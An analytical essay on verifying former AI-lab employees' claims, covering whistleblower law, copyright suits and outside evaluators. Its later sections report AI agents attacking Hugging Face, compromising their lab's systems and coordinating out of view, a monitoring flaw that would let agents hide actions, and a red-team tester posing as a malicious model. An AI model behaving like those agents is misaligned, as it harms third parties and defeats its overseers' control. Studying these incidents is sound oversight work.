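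In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was not clear what either man had leaked. They also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. The alliance suggested a possible motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner, but it wasn't evidence that OpenAI had dismissed him for that reason.

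In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this revealed nothing, because OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment team a four-year deadline in 2023. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he denies that the document contained sensitive information and says that OpenAI also questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company.

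He also attributes his dismissal to the security memo he sent to the board. NDTV quotes him as saying the company made clear that the memo was "a major reason" he was fired, which OpenAI denies.

Both sides agree that he shared an internal document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for sharing it if he had never written to the board. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint and still have acted on it only because he had become a nuisance.

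Izmailov's dismissal gives OpenAI's account a little support, since he is not known to have sent the board a memo. If the company dismissed him only for leaking, it might have done the same to Aschenbrenner. But nobody outside the company knows what Izmailov shared, and it may have been much more serious than what Aschenbrenner shared.

The reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal is disputed. Publishing the draft he asked outsiders to comment on would show how sensitive it was, but if it is as sensitive as OpenAI says, the company has a good reason not to publish it. Better evidence would be the managers' messages from the weeks before the dismissal and a record of how OpenAI treated other employees who asked outsiders to comment on drafts.

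### Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 left a fuller public record, because emails from both sides came out within days. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs and risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused, she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity.

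Google refused the conditions and said it accepted her resignation. It also said she would leave that day because her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. The emails show that she had offered to leave later if Google turned down her conditions, and that Google then ended her employment at once. Why Google was unwilling to wait matters more than what to call her departure, and the two sides still disagree about the reason.

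Google and Timnit Gebru also disagree about the paper she co-wrote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. In December 2020, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology negatively. The paper passed a conference's peer review and came out in March 2021.

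The claim that Google's review went beyond ordinary quality checks is *corroborated* by Gebru's colleagues and by documents Reuters saw. Those documents don't show why managers objected to her paper, and Dean could have had honest doubts about its scholarship. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the effect of her departure on staff and promised a review of what had happened. Google changed its procedures for departures in February 2021 but did not publish that review's findings. Comparing the comments on her paper with those on other papers submitted just as late would show whether reviewers had treated it differently.

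The two cases resemble Beiermeister's. In each, the employer gave a reason that could have justified dismissal by itself, and the employee suspected a different one. Personnel files might show which reason mattered more, but companies usually keep them private, partly to protect the employee and anyone who complained. A lawsuit can force a company to hand them over. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Gebru appears to have sued, so Devin Kim's case against xAI is more likely to produce such records.

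### Limits on publishing at OpenAI

Brundage's account supported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that OpenAI's publication rules held researchers back, and OpenAI didn't contest it. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that a spokesperson said Brundage would have a wider impact as an independent researcher. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. The offer is some evidence that OpenAI did not want to silence him, though a company may also fund a critic to keep him friendly.

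Brundage's farewell message to colleagues complicates Kokotajlo's description of a "chilling effect". The message, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication, says that people nearly always overestimate the downside of raising concerns. But he was talking about speaking up inside the company, and his complaint was about what he could tell people outside it. The newsletter suggests that he may have kept his public criticism mild to avoid putting careful researchers off joining OpenAI. This is possible, but by that reasoning a reader could treat a mild letter as just as damning as a harsh one.

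Sworn testimony describes how OpenAI's leaders reacted to one unwelcome paper. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a director, published an article that criticised OpenAI. Meyer writes that Altman had "laid into" her over it. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls that the article praised Anthropic and says that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. But readers may take a director's criticism as the board's verdict on the company, so the episode is only weak evidence of how OpenAI treated its researchers' papers.

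When Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in 2025, he told colleagues that his team was moving away from genuine research and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*, which relays a WIRED report. Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to the economy and preferred favourable findings.

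Jason Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and was responsible for the effects of the technology it released. He wanted it to build solutions as well as raise problems.

Kwon's memo, as quoted, doesn't say whether OpenAI had held back any study. A company can reasonably ask its economists to suggest remedies, but delaying a finding until someone has a remedy would keep bad news from the public. The claim that OpenAI grew reluctant to publish unfavourable economic research is *corroborated*, but only by unnamed people. Whether the team had become an advocacy arm is *disputed*. Zoë Hitzig, another economist, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's research when she resigned, but she may have relied on the same conversations with colleagues.

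The useful record for settling this would be a list of every study that OpenAI's staff proposed or finished, with the reviewers' comments and the reason for each refusal. Counting published papers would not be enough. Suppose the company's economists finished ten studies, five with encouraging results and five with worrying ones, and the company published all five encouraging studies and one worrying one. Readers would see five encouraging papers out of six, just as they would if the economists had done only those six studies and the company had published them all.

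### Balaji and copyright law

Suchir Balaji was an AI researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, though he did not work on safety. He left in August 2024, and in October he said the company had broken copyright law by training its models on protected material from the web. He told the New York Times that this practice was unsustainable for the internet.

His claim differs from most departure claims because the main facts are not in doubt. OpenAI accepts that it trains on copyrighted text. It told Meyer that it uses publicly available data "in a manner protected by fair use", an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

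- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the work.

In a blog post, Balaji discussed these factors, focusing on the market. He argued that ChatGPT had reduced traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, because its answers could replace the site's. Balaji was a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and Meyer notes that many copyright lawyers think the fair-use defence should succeed. Ed Newton-Rex, who had run the audio team at Stability AI, made a similar argument when he left that company in 2023, but agreement between two insiders is weak evidence of what the law is.

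American courts have since made three important rulings about AI training, none of them on OpenAI.

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling on fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, federal trial court in California, June 2025 | Books, to train Claude | Training was fair; keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, same court, June 2025 | Books, to train Meta's language models | Fair on the evidence these authors offered |
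| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, Third Circuit appeals court, 29 September 2026 | Summaries of legal points, to train a search tool | Not fair |

Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The settlement was over the pirated library and, despite its size, was not a defeat for AI training, which the judge had called "exceedingly transformative".

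In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria warned that a flood of AI-written text could harm the market for the originals, and that this could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence, as The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains. His warning is close to Balaji's argument, but Meta won because the authors who sued had not proved such harm.

ROSS lost for reasons that may not apply to a chatbot. It had built a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and could have used freely available court opinions instead of Westlaw's summaries. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying". The court also held the loss of a growing market for licensing training data against ROSS, which may help publishers in other cases. But ROSS's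 tool only found existing passages, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the judges expressly distinguished it from systems that write new text.

These rulings can't settle Balaji's claim, because fair use depends on the particular works, product and market. A judge who finds that Claude did not replace a novel has not considered whether ChatGPT replaces a news report or a programmer's answer. The rulings also don't bind the New York court hearing OpenAI's case, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another and the Third Circuit does not cover New York.

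The New York case combines suits by authors, the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims about training. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI's defence (Eslinger, 2026, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*), but its opinion doesn't bind the judge. He does not appear to have ruled by late November.

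The case has produced evidence on Balaji's main point. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes an internal message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and posed an existential threat to publishers. Microsoft found that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. Turley's message is an admission against OpenAI's interest and supports Balaji's view that chatbots can replace their sources. The Microsoft figures are harder to apply to training, because a chatbot can also look up an article and summarise it when asked.

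OpenAI answers that its models hardly ever reproduce articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one for every 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the expert's search was sound, this is a good answer to the charge that ChatGPT gives users copies of articles. It doesn't answer Balaji's argument, because a summary in new words can also replace the original for a reader.

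Whether OpenAI broke the law is disputed. A final judgment, after any appeals, would settle the question only for the works in that case. If OpenAI lost over news articles, that would not establish that it had infringed copyright in everything else it copied from the web.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

Some of the labs' denials have held up. No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's statement that it never took back anyone's vested equity, and later research supports Google's answer to Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI organisation. Lemoine tested whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, produced hateful or discriminatory language. In June 2022 he said publicly that it was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings and experiences.

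His main evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA described itself as a person and wrote that it feared being switched off. Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him that July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

The transcript could not have shown that LaMDA was sentient. Google had trained LaMDA on human writing and dialogue, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would have produced similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine also asked leading questions. Early in the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA later said that time with friends and family made it happy, though it had neither. Lemoine and a colleague had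 also edited their questions and assembled the transcript from several conversations.

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked several AI systems for them, including language models of the same general type as LaMDA. They concluded that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with more of these features.

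Lemoine's claim is therefore *undercut*, but nobody has disproved it. Scientists do not agree on a theory of consciousness, and there is no accepted test for sentience that would settle the matter. Google also had a commercial interest in the answer it gave. It was right on the narrower point that a conversation like this one is not evidence of an inner life.

The reason for Lemoine's dismissal is also much clearer than in Aschenbrenner's case, because Lemoine had published the transcript himself and anyone could see what he had disclosed.

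### The breakthrough said to have led to Altman's removal

The other claim that has held up poorly came from anonymous sources, not from anyone who had left. On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter. They said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was a key development before the board fired Altman.

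The discovery was Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a system that could reportedly solve school-level maths problems. This mattered because language models were then unreliable at maths, and a system that could reason its way to correct answers might eventually help with research.

The Decoder noted that Reuters had not seen the letter and did not present it as the only reason for the dismissal. A source told The Verge that the board had never received it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) said it was unclear whether anyone had written such a letter.

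There is better evidence that Q* existed. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to one of Reuters' sources, Mira Murati had acknowledged it in a message to staff. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a conference that in the last couple of weeks he had been in the room for one of four great advances in OpenAI's history. The timing alone doesn't show that the advance led to his dismissal, because a laboratory that often makes advances will sometimes make one shortly before it dismisses somebody.

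The day after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not the company's safety or security practices. In its later summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI also ruled out the pace of development as a cause.

Later sworn testimony from the people who removed Altman fits OpenAI's explanation much better than the story about Q*. Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) summarised the former directors' criticism as being about honesty and integrity. Sutskever made similar charges in his memo, and he answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

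The strongest evidence against the Q* story is that Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, so an advance from the autumn of 2023 cannot have given him the idea. The witnesses also had little reason to hide a dangerous discovery, because it would have made a widely ridiculed decision look prudent. Even if they kept the technical details secret, they could have said that a discovery had alarmed them.

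The claim that a breakthrough prompted the dismissal is *undercut*. Whether researchers wrote to the board about Q* is *disputed*. A dated copy of the letter, with proof that a director received it, would settle that question. It could also show that the letter added to the directors' unease, which their testimony about a pattern does not rule out.

Lightcap's statement has not held up completely. The complaints against Altman also covered GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, so safety practices were part of the dispute, though no dangerous invention appears to have started it.

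## Why former employees' claims are rarely verified independently

The labs own most of the evidence that could settle the disputed and untested claims. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. More than two years later, nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed or refuted his claim.

### From a resignation to a public finding

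Saunders's best proof would have been OpenAI's own records, such as access logs or reports of the weaknesses he described. Departing employees normally have to leave such records behind, and anyone who copies them risks a lawsuit for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect someone who gives the same records to a newspaper.

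Former employees without records have to rely on memory, and they may still owe the lab a duty of confidentiality. Mrinank Sharma could not share two internal documents explaining his concerns about Anthropic. Saunders gave the senators no dates or technical details, perhaps for a similar reason or because the details could have helped a thief. Readers can't tell whether a former employee is being vague to keep secrets or because they know little.

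Former employees may also stay quiet for financial reasons. OpenAI dropped the exit terms that put critics' vested equity at risk, but former employees may still hold shares they can sell only when the company allows it. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it never threatens them.

Journalists can get around some of these problems by promising anonymity, as Kahn did for his six sources on the Superalignment team's compute. This protects the sources but makes their accounts harder to assess, and later writers may repeat the claim with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that leading AI companies have sometimes "fallen short of commitments to invest in safety". For this point it cites Kahn's article, not the knowledge of its co-author Miles Brundage, who worked at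 OpenAI when the company made its compute pledge. Whether OpenAI broke that pledge is still disputed.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions and does not appear to have answered Saunders's claim directly. Reporters cannot force a company to reply, and it may have good reasons for silence, such as a pending lawsuit or a weakness it has not finished fixing.

A lawsuit can verify former employees' claims independently, though many end or are paused too early to do so. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI failed because he had sued too late. The Florida case against Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits. In February 2026 a judge paused twelve cases over ChatGPT, along with any requests for documents in them.

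Some of the conduct that troubled researchers was lawful. In May 2024, no American law set a minimum time for testing GPT-4o or required OpenAI to give a safety team the compute it had promised. A regulator usually needs to suspect a breach of a law it enforces before it demands a company's records, so a claim can be true and serious without giving any agency cause to investigate.

### Who can demand the evidence

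Several public bodies can compel a lab to produce evidence, but each can use its powers only for certain purposes.

| Body | What it can demand | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to a case | Obtained testimony from OpenAI's former leaders in Musk's lawsuit |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Records and testimony about possible breaches of securities law | Received the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements; has announced no action on it |
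| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Records about unfair or deceptive business practices, and special reports on an industry | Demanded records from OpenAI in 2023; ordered seven companies to report on companion chatbots in 2025 |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena | Heard Saunders and other former insiders; individual members sent OpenAI letters |
| State attorneys general | Records about possible breaches of state law | Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026; those of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments when it restructured in 2025 |
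| European Commission | Documents from providers of general AI models, and access to the models | Has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026; appears to have published no finding against a frontier lab under them |

Musk's lawsuit produced more sworn evidence about OpenAI's leaders than any agency has made public. This was partly luck, because Musk's lawyers raised Sam Altman's honesty only to discredit him as a witness. A case based only on written contracts might have revealed almost nothing about what he told his board.

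Letters from members of Congress were a much weaker way to check the claims. The senators who asked OpenAI in 2024 about its compute pledge could not compel a full answer, and the company gave no figure. A committee could have subpoenaed the budget records, but that usually requires the chair's support or a majority vote.

The SEC might have tested some of the claims about Altman's candour. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors, and had sought internal communications. The SEC appears not to have published any findings. If it read Altman's messages and found nothing wrong, that would count in his favour, but outsiders don't know what it read or concluded.

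The FTC can treat a broken promise as deception if the promise was likely to affect consumers' choices. OpenAI's rules for advertisements in ChatGPT might qualify, because people may rely on them when deciding what to tell the chatbot. The compute pledge would be a harder case, since few customers are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of the Superalignment team's budget.

### What the newer laws add

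After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the main ways to make labs more transparent, and proposed legal protection for outside evaluators too. It noted that a lab could take a serious risk without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report such risks in good faith. Brundage and Helen Toner were among the 22 reviewers of the draft, so some support for these ideas came from people who had criticised OpenAI.

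California adopted part of this advice in SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A former employee who says a lab skipped a test required by its own framework may now be describing a breach of the law.

SB 53 also forbids labs to retaliate against certain employees, or to use contracts to silence them, when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send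 monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These limits exclude much of what departing researchers have said. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a warning about flattery or advertising would rarely qualify. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, might not have been a covered employee. Jan Leike probably would have been, but the law does not protect posts on X.

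Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated summaries of whistleblower reports each year. The summaries may show that employees are using the law, but they won't let anyone match a report to a particular claim. Labs must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but most kinds of incident the law defines as critical involve death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

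New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, so whistleblowers rely on the state's general labour law. That law covers more people than SB 53, because it protects former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees.

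The EU AI Act gives officials the strongest power to check a lab's account independently. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers former workers, to breaches of the Act. The directive can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time, but it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most of the researchers who have criticised the labs worked in California.

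The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let a foreign entity acquire the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public. It could cover some dangerous but lawful conduct. It would also cover a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's about foreign spies, whether he gave it to Congress or to his managers. According to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the senator's office, the bill covers both current and former employees.

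The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee who proved retaliation get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill had not advanced by June 2026, more than a year after the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups urged that committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

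### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Whistleblower cases in older industries give some idea of what such laws would need to do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about the person, the organisation and what happened.

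Where the sources did not settle a question, Beri and Baker gave a range. They found that:

- organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, most often by harassing or dismissing them;
- whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, but helped those of 17% to 30%;
- at least 87% had a moral motive, although at least 33% also had a grudge and 27% had a financial one;
- only 13% sought anonymity;
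- half first reported the problem to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside by their final report.

At least 77% reported while still working for the organisation. But many of the AI researchers spoke publicly only when they left, and by then they had lost access to the records that could support their claims. Some, including Aschenbrenner and Sharma, had complained internally first, but outsiders could not check those complaints until they heard about them.

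The mixture of motives is a reason not to dismiss a claim just because the person making it has a grudge, but it doesn't make moral conviction a sign of accuracy. All 30 cases were successful, so Beri and Baker cannot compare people who were right with people who were wrong. Their sources also favoured famous cases, which probably explains why so few people were anonymous. None of the cases came from a frontier lab, so the figures don't show how often these labs retaliate.

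Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office that would offer AI whistleblowers protection, anonymous reporting, legal advice and rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a higher share. But such a reward depends on a penalty, so someone who exposed lawful conduct would get no reward.

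An office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift through them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. The SEC gave awards to 47 people that year, some of whom may have come forward much earlier. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the simplest ways to check whether AI developers are following rules, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

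### METR's six days at OpenAI

An outside investigator with access to a lab's records does not have to rely on anyone's memory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got such access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

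OpenAI first invited METR's team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps, and the company invited the team back twice. By the last visit, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

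The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent, which had organised much of the others' work. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times report. If OpenAI had held the team to the original two days, METR might have published a seriously mistaken account.

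The team could not read all the material in the time available, so it used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of it. This was awkward because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it tended to accept the agents' explanations. METR found no evidence that the model had lied to the team, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

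METR could not query the experimental model that ran the other 95% or so of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what these limits left out, including whether the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's and other systems, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the New York Times that the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part his colleague could study.

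OpenAI's own admission, rather than METR's evidence, bears out Leike's warning about monitoring. METR's evidence shows in detail what the agents did while nobody was watching, but the terms of its work did not allow the team to judge the company's safeguards.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged in a footnote that its work depended on good relations with companies, and that it had made some judgements about the text partly to avoid discouraging labs from inviting investigators again.

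Some critics concluded that the investigation was not independent. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that METR should have asked to see the earlier events and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. That might have embarrassed OpenAI into agreeing, but it might also have left the public with only OpenAI's report, which covered the whole two months in less depth. METR was open about the limits of its investigation, which makes its report more useful because readers can see which conclusions rest on the transcripts and which rest on OpenAI's statements.

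METR had itself called for a more thorough inquiry shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to investigate what motivated agents to misbehave and how their training produced those motives, or at least to review the lab's own work on this. The August investigation covered the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack but not the causes in their training.

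### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement in September 2026, committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access".

METR had already assessed the risk of agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that assessment, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was a malicious version of Claude and looking for ways to escape detection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR returned to Anthropic from August to October and produced its estimate of how fast the company's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

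OpenAI had run a trial too, from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher each from METR and Redwood could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). This independently supports Leike's view that monitoring needed more work, though OpenAI built the system after he left. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

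The researchers saw more of OpenAI's systems than the August investigators did, but could publish less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared the terms with Altman's promise. Apollo was to work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could speak to and could withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds. Transluce would have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved. METR's assessment would be narrower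 than the one it had proposed in October. Goodfire announced "deep access" without defining it.

Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article relies largely on the announcements. Under the announced terms, Apollo and Transluce have less access than an employee studying the same subject normally would. METR's and Goodfire's terms are too vague to compare. Altman's pledge has led to real assessments, but there is no public evidence yet that he has kept it in full.

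OpenAI has some reason to be careful about giving outsiders access to its models. Evaluators may later work for a rival, and stolen model weights would be valuable. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the New York Times that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have secrets to protect. Regulators in those industries have legal powers, while a frontier lab can usually end a voluntary assessment whenever it wants.

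Embedded evaluators would also leave many older claims unresolved. They can test today's safeguards, but they would have no reason to search for Altman's messages to Mira Murati in 2023. And if they find evidence that supports a former employee, a confidentiality agreement may stop them from disclosing it.

### What the missing evidence could hide

Because so many claims remain untested, a count of the tested ones can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that former employees make 20 claims, and later evidence bears out 8, undercuts 2 and leaves 10 untested. If the evidence is right in each case, 80% of the tested claims are true, but the share of all 20 that are true could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

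The share of all 20 could be anywhere from 40%, if all the untested claims are false, to 90%, if they are all true. For *n* claims, of which evidence bears out *b* and leaves *u* untested, the true share lies between

*b*/*n* and (*b* + *u*)/*n*.

Beri and Baker used the same method for their 30 whistleblowers. They knew that 15 had a postgraduate degree but could not find out whether 5 others did, so they reported a range of 50% to 67%.

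Untested claims may not be true as often as tested ones, because the tested claims were not chosen at random. Reporters choose claims they can check, and often publish only what they can confirm. A leaked contract can prove that a company threatened its employees' equity, but hardly any document could disprove a claim that someone at a lab felt pressure to cut corners. True claims may therefore be more likely than false ones to be settled.

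Suppose that 10 of the 20 claims are true, and that reporters and courts settle 8 of the true ones but only 2 of the false ones. They would still bear out 8 claims and undercut 2. The success rate among tested claims would be 80%, although former employees were right only half the time.

The bias could also run the other way. A lab has the most reason to hide the records that would damage it most, so the untested claims might include many that are serious and true. If 18 of the 20 claims were true and the lab had hidden the evidence for 10 of them, the tested claims would again be 8 true and 2 false.

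A fairer test would list every claim before anyone knew which ones would produce evidence, then investigate a random selection. Beri and Baker chose their cases at random, but from lists of people who had already succeeded. For claims about the labs, investigators would also need the power to see internal records for each claim selected, including records the company would prefer to keep private.
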